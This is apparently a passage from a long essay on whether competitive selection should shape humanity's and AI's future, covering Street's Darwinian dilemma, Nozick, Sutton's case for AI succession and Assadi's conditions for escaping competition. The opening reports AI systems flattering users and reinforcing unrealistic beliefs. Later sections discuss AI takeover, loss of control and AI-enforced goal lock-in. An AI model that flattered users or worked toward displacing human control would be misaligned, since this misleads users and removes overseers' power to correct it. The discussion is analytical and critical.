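The fitness of current AI systems can depend heavily on what people reward. Heylighen argues that people select these systems for usefulness, which produces submissive and sycophantic behaviour instead of a drive to dominate. He thinks the danger is that a system will confirm users' unrealistic beliefs and make them more extreme. If customers paid for accuracy as judged by independent examiners, a less flattering system might spread. Lo and Zhao argue that when people restrict the deployment of systems they judge to be pursuing their own goals, behaviour that benefits humans becomes more advantageous. Once the restrictions are lifted, selection again favours whatever spreads best without them, so a government that lifted them to let the market decide would be changing which systems were likely to succeed.

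Human rules do not decide every contest. They had no effect on the one between dinosaurs and early mammals, and they may not reach colonists in distant galaxies. Rules also cannot make every variant competitive. No property law could have made an acre of forest feed as many foragers as farmers. But within a society, even a decision to have no rules favours people who are good at violence. The instruction to "let the best competitor win" is therefore incomplete until someone specifies which methods are allowed.

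### What has to succeed, and by when

Hanson's example of the colour purple also comes up in Minds Almost Meeting, where he and Callard imagine a town whose great cause is getting people to wear pink and purple. Suppose people everywhere take up the colours, but the town is destroyed and forgotten. Callard says that if the colours were all the town cared about, its culture has still been transmitted on a large scale. Hanson answers that only one piece of the culture survived. They agree about what happened, so their disagreement is about what has to survive for the town to have succeeded.

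Callard also asks whether a culture should prefer to double its numbers or to double its share of the world. Suppose it has 10 million members in a world of 100 million people. It might grow to 20 million in a world of 400 million, with its share falling from 10% to 5%, or shrink to 8 million in a world of 40 million, with its share rising to 20%. The first outcome is better if the goal is more members, and the second if it is more influence. Hanson replies that present behaviour is nowhere near the best for either goal. That may be true, but it leaves open which goal the culture should have.

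Some people do not want exact copies of what they value. Callard was writing a book about Socrates, and says it would be "some kind of hellscape" if people were still reciting it like a Bible in 200 years. That outcome would be a great success if measured only by the number of copies. She hopes instead that others will improve on the book's ideas.

The period matters as well. Suppose two economies start at the same size. One grows at 5% a year, loses 95% of its output in a disaster after 50 years, and then resumes its old growth rate. The other grows at a steady 2%.

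| Time of comparison | Fast economy | Steady economy | Larger economy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year 50, before the disaster | 11.5 | 2.7 | Fast |
| Year 50, after the disaster | 0.6 | 2.7 | Steady |
| Year 100 | 6.6 | 7.2 | Steady |
| Year 120 | 17.4 | 10.8 | Fast |

The leader changes twice, and another disaster could change it again. Waiting for the final result does not help much, because everything may die in the end. Huxley expected life on Earth to reach a summit and then decline. Moore argued that the development from lower to higher forms that people call evolution is only a temporary process that needed particular conditions. Under other conditions, he argued, the same laws of nature would produce decline or the extinction of humanity.

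A biologist can choose a unit to count and a period to count it over without making a moral judgement. In a study of how drug resistance spreads, for example, it makes sense to count bacteria over the course of an infection. Values come in when someone uses the result to decide what ought to inherit the future. Saying that a civilisation succeeded because its machines survived implies that the survival of its people was not essential.

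### Does the fallacy count against every theory of value?

In *Neo Social Darwinism*, Hanson replies that the charge of a naturalistic fallacy counts against every specific theory of moral value as much as against his. He is right about Moore's argument, which Moore used against people who define "good" as "pleasant" as well as those who define it as "more evolved". It would apply equally to defining "good" as "what satisfies the most preferences". If it refuted every theory that names something as good, very little of ethics would be left.

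But most people who value happiness argue that happiness is good, not that "good" means "happy". Someone who values survival can do the same without committing a fallacy. Doing so concedes the critics' point, however, because "whatever lasts is good" is then an explicit moral premise that others can compare with rival premises. It compares badly with the premise that happiness is good, because it implies that a lethal plague is an improvement on the mammals it kills. Valuing happiness does not imply this, though it has its own difficult cases, such as whether to plug into a machine that provides endless pleasant illusions.

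Hanson can avoid this difficulty because his argument does not need the premise. If selection is only a means, he can condemn the plague for destroying whatever he wanted to promote. Someone who recommends giving the winner our loyalty merely because it won cannot give the same answer.

Facts about evolution may still matter to ethics in another way. In *Who's Afraid of the Naturalistic Fallacy?*, Curry (2006) defends a view he finds in David Hume, that values are projections of natural human desires and moral values are projections of the desires that aim at the common good. Game theory and biology then help to explain why people have such desires. This view ties the foundations of morality closely to evolution, but it doesn't support whatever selection may favour next. If our successors lost the desires that aim at the common good, something would have gone wrong by the standard of those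 desires.

### Our values came from selection too

Defenders of selection can also reply that people who distrust its future products are judging them by values that selection itself produced. If selection is a poor guide to what is good, these critics seem to have no reason to trust their own judgement.

The philosopher Sharon Street developed the best-known version of this problem in *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value* (2006). She directed it at realists, who believe that some truths about value don't depend on any of our attitudes. A realist thinks, for example, that cruelty would be wrong even if everyone approved of it after careful thought.

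Street begins with how natural selection influenced what people value. Nearly everyone treats their own survival as worth pursuing, thinks they owe more to their children than to strangers, and sees a kindness as a reason to return it. Creatures with the opposite attitudes would have walked off cliffs and attacked their young. Chimpanzees seem to have simpler versions of some of our attitudes. Street thinks that selection shaped basic tendencies to feel that certain things call for certain responses, and that our considered opinions developed from those tendencies but are not dictated by our genes. If we had evolved more like lions, males might feel that killing another male's offspring was called for, and our moral codes would probably be very different.

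The realist must then say how selection is related to the independent truths about value. There are two options, and Street thinks both fail.

**If there is no relation**, selection pushed our values in directions that had nothing to do with the truth. Street compares this to setting out for Bermuda and letting the wind and tides steer the boat, which might arrive, but only by luck. A realist could reply that careful reflection has corrected our values. Street answers that we can test a value only against other values, which selection also influenced.

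**Selection led us towards the truth.** On this view, which Street calls the tracking account, our ancestors survived because they could recognise what they had good reason to do. She treats it as a scientific hypothesis competing with others. Her alternative is that some values spread because they produced useful behaviour, whether or not they were true. Parents who felt they should protect their children left more descendants, which explains the feeling without any independent moral fact. She finds this explanation simpler, clearer and more informative.

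Street's own solution is to give up realism. On the kind of view she favours, what is valuable for a person depends on which of their values would survive being tested against the rest. Selection supplied many of the values people start with, so it is no surprise that what selection favoured overlaps with what is valuable. People can still be wrong. A man who thinks foreigners deserve worse treatment is mistaken if he would abandon that opinion after testing it against his other values.

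Realists have answered both sides of her dilemma. Artiga (2015), in *Rescuing Tracking Theories of Morality*, argues that the three main objections to a tracking relation are flawed. Skarsaune (2011), in *Darwin and moral realism*, considers the claim that pleasure is usually good and pain usually bad. If the claim is true, selection led us to a moral truth without having to detect it. If it is false, selection misled us, which a realist can accept. Skarsaune concludes that either way the dilemma adds nothing to the doubts realists already had. This persuasively defends realism's consistency, but it is less help in working out which of the two cases we are in.

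The dilemma matters to the dispute over selection because each answer to it has consequences for our successors' values as well as our own.

| View of value | Our present values | The future winners' values |
|---|---|---|
| Independent truths exist, and selection tracks them | Mostly reliable | Possibly better than ours, if the tracking continues |
| Independent truths exist, and selection has no relation to them | Probably unreliable | No more reliable than ours |
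| Value depends on the attitudes of those who hold it | A proper guide for us, after reflection | A proper guide for them, after reflection |

Only the tracking account gives a general reason to defer to whatever wins. But that account would also have to hold for minds very different from ours. Knowing what one has reason to do may have helped hunters on a savannah, but it may not help an AI system whose spread depends on pleasing customers. Among Blume and Easley's traders, even those with accurate beliefs about a fair coin did not always survive.

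If selection has no relation to independent truths about value, we have reason to doubt our values, but more selection will not make them more reliable. A sailor who learns that the wind has been steering the boat has no reason to expect more wind to bring it to Bermuda. On Street's own view, people can use their values to judge the future without first showing that those values have a reliable origin. Their successors could do the same with their own values, and might reach the opposite verdict. The dilemma therefore undermines both the claim to know that selection leads to moral truth and the claim to guide the future in the name of moral truth, but people can still act on what they care about after reflection.

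Suffering may be a partial exception to this stalemate. Street argues that a sensation counts as pain only if the creature having it feels moved to avoid or stop it. If that is right, a future of terrified workers would be bad judged by the workers' own attitudes as well as ours, and we could see what was wrong with it without comparing two civilisations' moral codes.

### Would steering impose our values on our successors?

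Another reply is that steering forces today's values on people who may come to reject them. Advanced technology could make it possible to enforce those values, not just argue for them. Assadi describes how AI systems that run a society might keep copies of their original goals and restore them whenever their goals drifted. Leaders who did not age could also stay in power indefinitely. Later generations might have good arguments for change but be unable to act on them, and their rulers would treat every new moral idea as an error to correct.

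This is a strong objection to fixing values permanently, but a weaker defence of open competition, which also gives our successors values they did not choose. Nobody can consent in advance to the process that forms them. Declining to guide that process does not give our successors a choice, just as parents who decline to teach a child any language do not leave the child free to pick one.

We also can't settle the matter by asking which policy our successors would approve of, because different policies produce different successors. Suppose one policy leads to a billion musicians who are glad the world has music, and the other leads to a trillion agents devoted to growth who are glad it grew. Each group endorses the policy that led to it. If we count approvals, growth wins by a thousand to one, but only because that policy produces more successors.

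The strongest form of the objection is that we should leave later people able to change course. That rules out some steering, such as setting permanent goals, but not all of it, since a society that taxes certain ways of life can later repeal the tax. It also counts against some competition, because if competition eliminates every conscious mind, nobody will be left to reconsider.

Some forms of steering are designed with this in mind. Bostrom suggests that people who plan to modify their own minds could make a "safety pact" that lets someone they trust reverse the change if their earlier selves would have objected to it. The pact would have a time limit, so that the new self could take over once it had shown that nothing had gone badly wrong. But the earlier self's values would still take priority until then, and a person who had learned something from the change might have to wait before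 being allowed to keep what they had learned.

Assadi considers whether values might converge as people learn more. This could happen because there are independent moral truths to discover, or because people who reflect in similar ways reach similar conclusions. In either case, a society could aim to protect reflection without deciding its outcome. But somebody would still have to say what counts as good reflection, and Assadi acknowledges that different methods might lead to different results.

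### Valuing an open process

The best defence of letting selection run is that an open process respects people's liberty or is fair. A person who values the process for either reason may accept whatever comes of it, so this defence makes no claim about where selection leads.

The philosopher John Rawls distinguished two kinds of procedure. A criminal trial aims to convict the guilty and free the innocent, a result that is right independently of the procedure, and a trial that often got this wrong would need reform. A fair game of cards has no such independent standard, so whoever wins under the rules should win. People who value competition for its discoveries treat it like a trial and need evidence that it discovers the right things, while people who value an open process treat it like a game and do not need that evidence.

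Robert Nozick gave the best-known argument from liberty in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). Suppose everyone starts with a fair share of wealth, and a million people each choose to pay 25 cents extra to watch the basketball player Wilt Chamberlain. He ends up $250,000 richer, and the new distribution is very unequal. Nozick asks who could complain, since everyone who paid did so willingly. To preserve the original distribution, a government would have to keep interfering with people's free choices. Applied to the long-run future, the argument implies that if a civilisation changes beyond recognition through voluntary exchanges, nobody has been wronged.

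This defence avoids most of the difficulties of the others. It doesn't depend on a forecast, so nobody can refute it by predicting a bad outcome. It also needs no measure of success, so its defenders don't have to choose between numbers and influence or between one century and the next. They can even condemn Bostrom's plague, because the mammals did not consent to it. But they have to accept the critics' objection, because they have chosen to act on a moral premise, that liberty or fairness matters more than results.

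The defence also justifies much less than a general trust in selection. It excludes contests decided by conquest, fraud or theft, because they do not respect liberty. Such contests make up a large part of human history, probably including much of the spread of farming. Nozick required that property originally be acquired justly and that past injustices be put right. He also denied that someone may take the only water hole in a desert and charge what they like for the water. By the same reasoning, a lineage that claimed every reachable star might wrong those who came later, even if it took nothing from anyone.

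Liberty and fairness may also require different rules, and calling the process "open" does not settle what fairness means. Fairness could mean that everyone keeps what they gain by voluntary exchange, in which case a government should not redistribute wealth. But if it means that each generation competes on roughly equal terms, the government must redistribute constantly, because otherwise the grandchildren of early winners will start far ahead.

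Consent becomes harder to judge when the contestants can be designed. A company might create software workers who want only to work and would willingly accept any contract it offered. Every exchange would be voluntary in a narrow sense, but the rules of exchange do not settle whether the company wronged the workers by giving them those desires. A defender of liberty has to decide that on other grounds.

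The hardest case is Bostrom's economy of modules, in which each person freely buys services until no conscious mind remains. Someone who values liberty because free lives are good lives has a reason to intervene before that happens, since nobody will be free afterwards. But someone who thinks people have an absolute right to make such trades can consistently refuse to intervene. Few people would find that refusal attractive, but it involves no naturalistic fallacy and no false claim to neutrality.

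A more moderate defender could treat openness as one value among several. Bostrom gives it some weight, since he thinks a "fossilized world" that banned all experiment would be undesirable in itself. A reader of *Neo Social Darwinism* argues for diversity because it helps a species survive unforeseen threats. That argument may be sound, but it supports diversity only as a means to survival, so it would no longer hold if uniformity turned out to be safer. Someone who values openness for its own sake would accept some extra danger to keep it.

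### Steering has to state its values too

The critics' argument that letting selection run is a value judgement also applies to interfering with it. The prediction that art and friendship will disappear is a reason to intervene only if art and friendship are worth keeping. Most readers will accept that premise so readily that they may not notice it. Bostrom's list of activities that give life meaning includes humour, love, dancing, philosophy, sport and parenting. A strict religious order might remove several of these and add worship, and so want a different tax.

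Steering also requires choosing what to measure and over what period. Bostrom says the aim should be to maximise the total resources that eudaemonic agents hold, or at least to keep that total above zero. He can therefore accept many agents of other kinds, such as unconscious robots that own property, provided they don't threaten the eudaemonic agents' place in the world. If robots made the economy ten times as large and left eudaemonic agents with 20% of it, those agents would have twice as much as when they owned everything. Someone who cared about political influence might still see the fall from 100% to 20% as a disaster.

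Supporters of steering therefore cannot win the argument just by showing that their opponents have values, and their opponents cannot avoid justifying non-intervention by calling it the default. There may be practical reasons for caution, since governments often misjudge the effects of what they do, but those reasons concern results, so people must weigh them against the results of doing nothing.

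Two people could agree on every fact and still disagree about whether to let selection run. Suppose both expect free trade among software minds to end in an unconscious economy after 10,000 years, and both expect a tax to prevent this by penalising billions of exchanges that the participants would have preferred to make. One supports the tax and the other opposes it. They disagree about how much the freedom of people living under the tax should count against the existence of conscious people later, and more research on selection would not settle that.

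## Can selection be stopped, and what follows if it cannot?

The two people who disagree about the tax both assume someone could levy it. If nobody can stop selection, they have much less to argue about. Richard Sutton, who helped found reinforcement learning (in which machines learn by trial and error), thinks AI has put us in roughly that position.

### Sutton's four premises

In *Richard Sutton*, a 2025 interview by Dwarkesh Patel, he gives four premises:

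1. No government or organisation speaks for all of humanity, and people do not agree on how to run the world.
2. Researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works.
3. They will not stop at the human level, and will reach superintelligence.
4. Over time, the most intelligent agents will gain resources and power.

Sutton concludes that AI, or humans enhanced by it, will inevitably succeed us, and he encourages people to think positively about this. Living things copy themselves without understanding how they work, whereas people design AI, and AI will design more AI. Sutton ranks this change as one of the four great stages of the universe. At a Shanghai conference, according to the Shanghai government's *AI fear exaggerated* (2025), he said we should embrace AI "with courage, pride and a sense of adventure". The summary of his talk *The future of AI* (2026) describes AI as the inevitable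 next step in the universe's development, "in which case it should be embraced".

The first premise is true today, but the argument needs it to stay true until succession happens. States can agree on one restriction without agreeing on how to run the world, as they did when they limited CFCs. Sutton also campaigns against the kind of agreement that would make the premise false. BetaKit's *Richard Sutton warns against “centralized control” of AI regulation based on fear* reports that he sees calls to pause AI, align it with people's goals or limit its computing power as attempts at central control. He may be right to fear such control, but an outcome is not inevitable if it depends on people continuing to take his advice. He prefers "decentralized cooperation", in which agents with different goals work together for mutual benefit. If that worked well enough to restrain dangerous AI, it would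 supply the coordination he assumes is missing.

The second premise is very likely true if it means only that people will build highly intelligent machines. Sutton is more cautious than many about when this will happen. He thinks that large language models are a dead end, and that AI must learn continually from its own experience. The Tech's *Richard Sutton talks vision for superintelligence in Dertouzos Lecture on May 13* (2026) reports that he admitted researchers do not yet have the reliable continual learning his design requires. Two months later, he said human-level AI might take 5, 10 or even 20 years, according to the Chinese journalist 胡 in *图灵奖得主理查德·萨顿* (2026). Others expect much faster progress, and may be right, since people could build such machines without his design and without understanding how they work. If they did, the argument for succession would not be affected, but Sutton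 would lose one of his reasons for pride, that we would at last understand the minds we create.

As for the third premise, nothing suggests that human intelligence is a physical maximum. A human brain has to fit through a birth canal and runs on about 20 watts, but a data centre can be far larger and use far more power. People could agree not to go beyond the human level, though, so the third premise depends partly on the first.

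The fourth is the least secure. Humans dominate chimpanzees largely through intelligence, so a large enough gap probably brings power, but smaller gaps often don't. Sutton remarks that most people have no influence over who controls atom bombs, and the few who do are not the most intelligent. A capable agent may also work for someone else, like the guard in Carlsmith's example. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them. By that definition, people could hand nearly all the world's work to AI and remain in control, as long as they chose the goals and the AI systems achieved them.

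Chin and colleagues also point out that people can lose control without AI gaining it. If automated trading disrupted food supplies so badly that no government could plan for the next harvest, people would have lost control of their food supply even though no AI had gained control of it.

Sutton calls his premises "clear and sure to happen". Someone who gave each premise a 90% chance, assuming the earlier ones were true, would give the conclusion about a 66% chance. That makes it likely enough to prepare for, but not inevitable.

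### From "will happen" to "should be welcomed"

Even if all four premises are true, it does not follow that anyone should be glad. Everyone dies, and it may be wise to accept that, but this is no reason to celebrate a death or bring it forward. The essay *Why I am not a successionist* makes a similar distinction. Its author could understand someone who thought humanity's end was inevitable and took comfort in AI surviving, but objects to being told to choose that end and be happy about it. In *Handing over humanity*, Ruxandra Teslo (2026) describes an employee of a large AI company who expects a superintelligence to rule us permanently. He thinks we can no longer stop this, but says, "It's not my preferred outcome".

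Sutton half agrees, since he tells Patel that "it's our choice" whether to be proud of AI or horrified by it. If inevitability leaves that choice open, it cannot be the reason for choosing pride. His other reasons are moral, and they would be equally good if we could prevent succession. He thinks the current state of the world is "pretty bad", so he is open to change, and he sees AI as a success in our long effort to understand the mind. According to the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *What is the future of AI alignment?*, he also thinks it would be unethical to treat powerful AI systems as slaves. Patel replies that he wants to know what kind of change it is before supporting it. Dissatisfaction with the tsar, he says, was not enough reason to welcome the Bolshevik Revolution, and we would not want to hand power to future Nazis merely because they were human.

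Sutton also says that change should be voluntary, which is hard to reconcile with inevitability. Someone might be free to refuse enhancement, but by Sutton's fourth premise they would lose resources and power to those who accepted it. He advises people to concentrate on their own goals and families, because trying to dictate the whole future leads to conflict. But when everyone attends only to local goals, competition can produce a result that none of them wanted, as it probably did when farming spread.

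Believing that an outcome is inevitable can also help to bring it about. Suppose ten companies would each stop at a certain level of AI if they expected the other nine to stop. If they all expect the others to carry on, they will all carry on, and their expectations will prove correct. The same would be true if they all expected the others to stop. *The Memetics of AI Successionism* suggests that people who build a technology they consider dangerous may find relief in believing that its takeover would be good. That would explain why the belief spreads, but it would not show that the belief is false.

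The computer scientist David Duvenaud, who co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*, accepts that competition is pushing people aside but denies that people have to let this happen. The Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Are humans becoming obsolete?* lists steps such as tracking AI's influence, regulating it, and making it easier for people to organise and defend their interests.

### Three conditions that could prevent an evolutionary future

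The idea that competition sets the course of history does not depend on AI. Allan Dafoe argued in *On Technological Determinism* (2015) that human choice is visible in particular inventions and decisions, but that military and economic competition constrains whole societies over longer periods. Japan seems a good example. It had restricted foreign contact for more than two centuries when American warships arrived in 1853. Within a few decades it had a conscript army, railways and modern factories. Its leaders chose each reform, but they could see what Western powers were doing to weaker states in Asia.

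Assadi describes three conditions that could each free people from this pressure: a world government, strong coordination among many powers, or a defensive advantage so great that a group could ignore its rivals. None is sure to work. A world government, for example, might let competition continue. But without at least one of them, he finds it hard to see how humanity could choose its future.

#### A world government

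The historical evidence is mixed. The largest social units have grown from small bands to superpowers, but no state has ever ruled the whole world. Such a state would also have to last. Earth may support life for roughly another billion years, so a world government that lasted a million years would cover only about 0.1% of that time.

States might create a world government voluntarily by giving more power to international bodies. At present these bodies mostly have to rely on incentives. The International Atomic Energy Agency, for example, can withhold help with civilian nuclear power, but it cannot force a country to give up a weapons programme. A new religion or ideology might also unite people in a way nobody now expects. Assadi remarks that someone in AD 600 asking which power would come to rule the Middle East and North Africa would have considered the Persians and the Byzantines, and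 missed the rise of Islam.

Conquest is the other route. The Industrial Revolution raised Britain's share of world output from about 1% to about 15%. Assadi suggests that a similar acceleration might take a country from 15% today to, say, 95%. But Britain's economy grew about 17-fold relative to the rest of the world's, and the same relative gain would take a country from 15% to only about 76%. Reaching 95% would require a relative gain of more than a hundredfold. Advanced AI might make that possible, unless several countries acquired it at about the same time.

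Wealth may not be enough, because a poor country with nuclear weapons can deter a rich one. A reliable defence against missiles could remove that obstacle even without a large difference in wealth. Control of space might matter too. Forethought has published a discussion of whether SpaceX's Starship rocket could give the United States about 99% of the world's launch capacity, and whether the country could then keep its rivals out of space. The rivals could respond, for example by jamming.

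#### Coordination without a world government

Rational states may fail to reach an agreement that would benefit them all, for two main reasons. The first is private information. Suppose two states dispute territory worth 100 units, and a war would cost each 10. If both know that the first state has a 60% chance of winning, it can expect 50 from war and its rival can expect 30. Both would therefore prefer any peaceful division that gave the first state between 50 and 70 to war. But if each believes it has a 75% chance of winning, each expects 65 from war, and no division of the territory can satisfy both.

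The states could correct this by sharing evidence of their strength, but that may be dangerous. The United States, for example, could not easily prove that it could retaliate after a nuclear attack without helping an enemy find its weapons. Assadi hopes that cryptography might one day let states prove such facts without revealing anything else. Reliable lie detectors, which do not exist yet, could let leaders show how determined they are, but technology may also improve deception.

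The other reason is that states cannot bind themselves. A state that accepts 60 units of territory today will be stronger tomorrow and may demand more. Lie detection doesn't solve this, because a leader can make a sincere promise and later change their mind or lose office. States could deposit large sums that they would forfeit if they broke the agreement. They might also build "treaty bots", machines that enforce an agreement without further orders from either side.

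Each side would have to trust the code in the machine that verifies warheads. In 2015 a programming contest asked for software that appeared to verify nuclear warheads honestly but secretly helped one side cheat. The winning program changed the amount of data it analysed, so that an object with very little fissile material could pass as a warhead. A state could use such a trick to get credit for dismantling weapons it had kept. A treaty to limit fast-growing AI systems would face similar problems, because each state would need to know that no one was secretly running them or planning to leave the treaty once ahead.

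Some writers expect advanced AI systems to solve both problems by showing one another their code and modifying themselves to keep promises. Assadi is not convinced, because if those systems resemble today's neural networks, their workings may be about as opaque to them as our brains are to us.

Agreement would be easier if people came to want the same things, or became so rich that seizing more was not worth the risk. But the second possibility depends on the human tendency to value each extra dollar less as one gets richer. Selection might favour agents without this tendency, so states may have a better chance of agreeing early, before competition has changed what the parties want.

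### A lower bound on the risk

Assadi uses the three conditions to put a minimum on the chance of an evolutionary future:

**P(evolutionary future) ≥ P(no world government) × P(no strong coordination, given no world government) × P(no strong defensive advantage, given neither of the others)**

The second and third probabilities are conditional because the obstacles overlap. If mutual distrust has prevented a world government, it will probably make treaties harder too.

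Suppose the three probabilities are 0.7, 0.7 and 0.6. Their product is 0.294, so the chance of an evolutionary future is at least about 29%. A more optimistic person who put each at 0.3 would get 0.027, or under 3%. These numbers are invented. Assadi does not recommend a particular estimate, and uses the formula to show how confident someone must be about the conditions to dismiss the possibility.

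The bound assumes that an evolutionary future is certain when all three conditions are absent. This may be too strong, because competition might favour something people would have chosen anyway, or technology might keep changing too fast for any one way of life to win. On the other hand, the bound leaves out every case in which a condition exists but does not help. The table shows the effect of changing these assumptions.

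| Assumption | Probabilities of 0.7, 0.7 and 0.6 | Three probabilities of 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Certain if all three conditions are absent, impossible otherwise | 29% | 2.7% |
| 50% likely if all three are absent, impossible otherwise | 15% | 1.4% |
| Certain if all three are absent, 10% likely otherwise | 36% | 12% |
| 50% likely if all three are absent, 10% likely otherwise | 22% | 11% |

For the optimist, most of the risk in the last two rows comes from conditions that exist but fail. Anyone who expects a world government therefore also needs to ask what it would do and how long it would last. All the figures assume that humanity survives and that uncontrolled AI does not seize power first. If there is a 20% chance that either assumption is false, the 29% falls to about 24%.

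### Could AI make values permanent?

In *AGI and Lock-In* (2022), Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue that artificial general intelligence would make it technically feasible to preserve a detailed set of goals almost perfectly, and to build an institution that competently pursues them for millions, and plausibly trillions, of years.

Digital storage is one reason. Suppose each copy of a piece of data has a 1% chance of corruption between checks, and at each check the institution restores the version that most copies share. With one copy, the chance of losing the data is 1%. With three it is about 0.03%, and with eleven it is less than one in two billion. These figures assume that the copies fail independently, so extra copies don't protect against an attacker or a design flaw that affects them all.

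A stored text can also be hard to apply to new circumstances. A constitution that protects "persons" may leave unclear whether software minds count. AI systems that understood the founders' intentions could settle such cases, and unlike human judges, they would not need to retire or die. But they would have to keep learning about the world. Sutton warns Patel that if a digital mind sent out copies of itself to learn new things, the information they brought back could contain viruses or hidden goals. An institution that refused such information would be safer from corruption but might make worse decisions.

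Permanent values also affect the future only if something protects the institution that holds them. If a faster-growing rival displaces it, the values may survive only in an archive. AI could help a world government or a treaty provide that protection for longer, but someone would have to establish it first. Making values permanent also doesn't guarantee that people chose them. For 1,000 years, competition could change what everyone wants, and the winners could then make the resulting values permanent. Assadi would call that an evolutionary future too, even though selection had stopped.

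### Does defence win in space?

A group that could settle somewhere and hold off any attacker would not need a government or treaty to protect its way of life. Millidge has analysed how a war between two galaxies might go, and Rob Wiblin, of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, explains the analysis in a talk. Millidge assumes that each side uses the energy of every star in its galaxy, that the galaxies are about 2.5 million light-years apart, and that both sides have reached the limits of known physics.

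A laser attack would give no warning, because nothing travels faster than light. An attacker who coordinated beams from across a galaxy could deliver, in about a thousandth of a second, enough energy to blow the Earth apart. But the attacker sees a target habitat as it was 2.5 million years ago, and the beam takes another 2.5 million years to arrive. If the habitat has changed its speed by 10 kilometres a second, it could be about 170 light-years from where the attacker expected.

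**High-speed projectiles** can steer as they approach, but they are slower than light. At 90% of the speed of light, a projectile would arrive about 280,000 years after the light from its launch. The defender could deflect it instead of destroying it. A sideways push of one metre per second, a year before impact, would make it miss by about 32,000 kilometres unless it could correct its course.

Invasion fleets have to slow down when they arrive. Marginal Revolution's *Is space warfare offense-dominant or defense-dominant?* (2026) quotes Millidge's point that the ships must carry fuel for braking, so the attacker has to accelerate that fuel too. If each tonne of ship needs nine tonnes of fuel to stop, the attacker must launch ten tonnes to deliver one. The fleet's exhaust also reveals its position during the thousands of years it spends slowing down.

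The best defence is to take hydrogen from the stars and spread it among billions of habitats on random, changing orbits. Millidge compares attacking such a civilisation to trying "to punch holes in a fog". Wiblin concludes that whoever settles a galaxy first will probably keep it.

The argument is persuasive for galaxies that have prepared, if no one discovers a new kind of weapon. It does not apply to people now, since we live on one planet in a predictable orbit. It may not apply between neighbouring solar systems either, because an attacker a few light-years away has much more recent information about its target. Whether attackers have the advantage is disputed even in orbit around the Earth. Townsend argues in *Strategic Choice and the Orbital Security Dilemma* that states wrongly believe they do, and that this belief is fuelling an arms race. Habitats that move may also be less efficient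 than large fixed structures, so people who want to be safe may have to accept slower growth.

An advantage in defence would stop only some kinds of selection. Until the galaxies are full, agents who spread faster will still claim more of them. Inside each galaxy, billions of habitats could go on competing with one another. Ideas can also spread across borders that are secure against attack. To escape competition altogether, a group would have to be secure against its nearest neighbours and able to prevent unwanted changes in its own members' values.

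### Other civilisations

A further difficulty, which Assadi credits to Finnveden, is that the problem returns whenever one civilisation meets another. A government that ended competition among everyone descended from Earth could still face rivals from elsewhere. In 2021 Hanson and three colleagues estimated that if we spread through space, we might meet another expanding civilisation in roughly 200 million to 2 billion years. They inferred this partly from how early humanity seems to have appeared in the universe's history, so the estimate depends on disputed assumptions.

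Even if every civilisation is peaceful inside its borders, competitive selection will still operate between civilisations, because those that expand early and quickly will hold more of the universe than those that stay at home. A strong defensive advantage would limit the effects of this selection, because a civilisation could keep the galaxies it had already settled. But a government that delayed expansion to reflect carefully might lose territory it would otherwise have reached first. Whether that would be a loss for the universe depends, as Wiblin says, on whether our descendants would use the territory better than whoever came instead.

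He thinks it very unlikely that aliens will destroy the Earth in the next thousand years, since nobody has done so in the past billion. That record is weaker evidence than it looks, because we would not be here if aliens had destroyed the Earth, an observation selection effect that Bostrom describes. Other galaxies provide better evidence. In 2015 Roger Griffith and colleagues looked for the waste heat of advanced civilisations in about 100,000 galaxies, and found no galaxy where a civilisation was clearly using most of the starlight.

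### What is left to decide

If nobody can stop selection, people may still be able to affect where it starts, what it rewards and how fast it goes.

Starting conditions matter most when early leads last. In Arthur's example of two equally good technologies, the first to get 21 users ahead won. If the first settlers of a galaxy usually keep it, the values of the earliest expeditions could matter for billions of years. Patel compares shaping those values to raising children. Parents cannot plan their children's whole lives, but they can try to make them honest and unwilling to do harm.

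The rules affect which of those values spread. Sutton accepts this too. The National University of Singapore's *Experience beats knowledge* (2025) quotes him as saying that we should change the world AI systems live in, instead of changing the systems, so that they see cooperation as the natural thing to do. This is a proposal to steer selection, and it might not need a central authority, since companies could refuse to deal with AI systems that break agreements. But if cheating is profitable and companies cannot detect it, someone will have to enforce the rules.

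People can also partly control the pace of selection. In the earlier example, a trait with a 1% advantage needed two and a half years to spread through software that copied itself daily. If a law limited copying to once a month, the trait would need about 77 years. It would still take over if nothing else changed, but people would have much longer to notice and respond. Slowing technological progress alone could have the opposite effect if Assadi is right that selection shapes institutions more when technology is stable.

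Assadi also warns that attempts to prevent value erosion may fail. He measures how tractable the problem is by how much the best achievable effort would reduce the risk. If that effort would lower the risk only from 30% to 28%, for example, the reduction is two percentage points. He suspects that the true figure is low. Value erosion is most dangerous if competition influences history more than leaders' decisions do, but in that case a decision to resist competition will probably have little influence.

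The effort could also increase other dangers. If it raised the chance of a permanent world tyranny by three percentage points, and that tyranny would be as bad as the outcome the effort was meant to prevent, it would do more harm than good. Assadi therefore thinks that promoting coordination among many powers may be more promising than promoting a world government.
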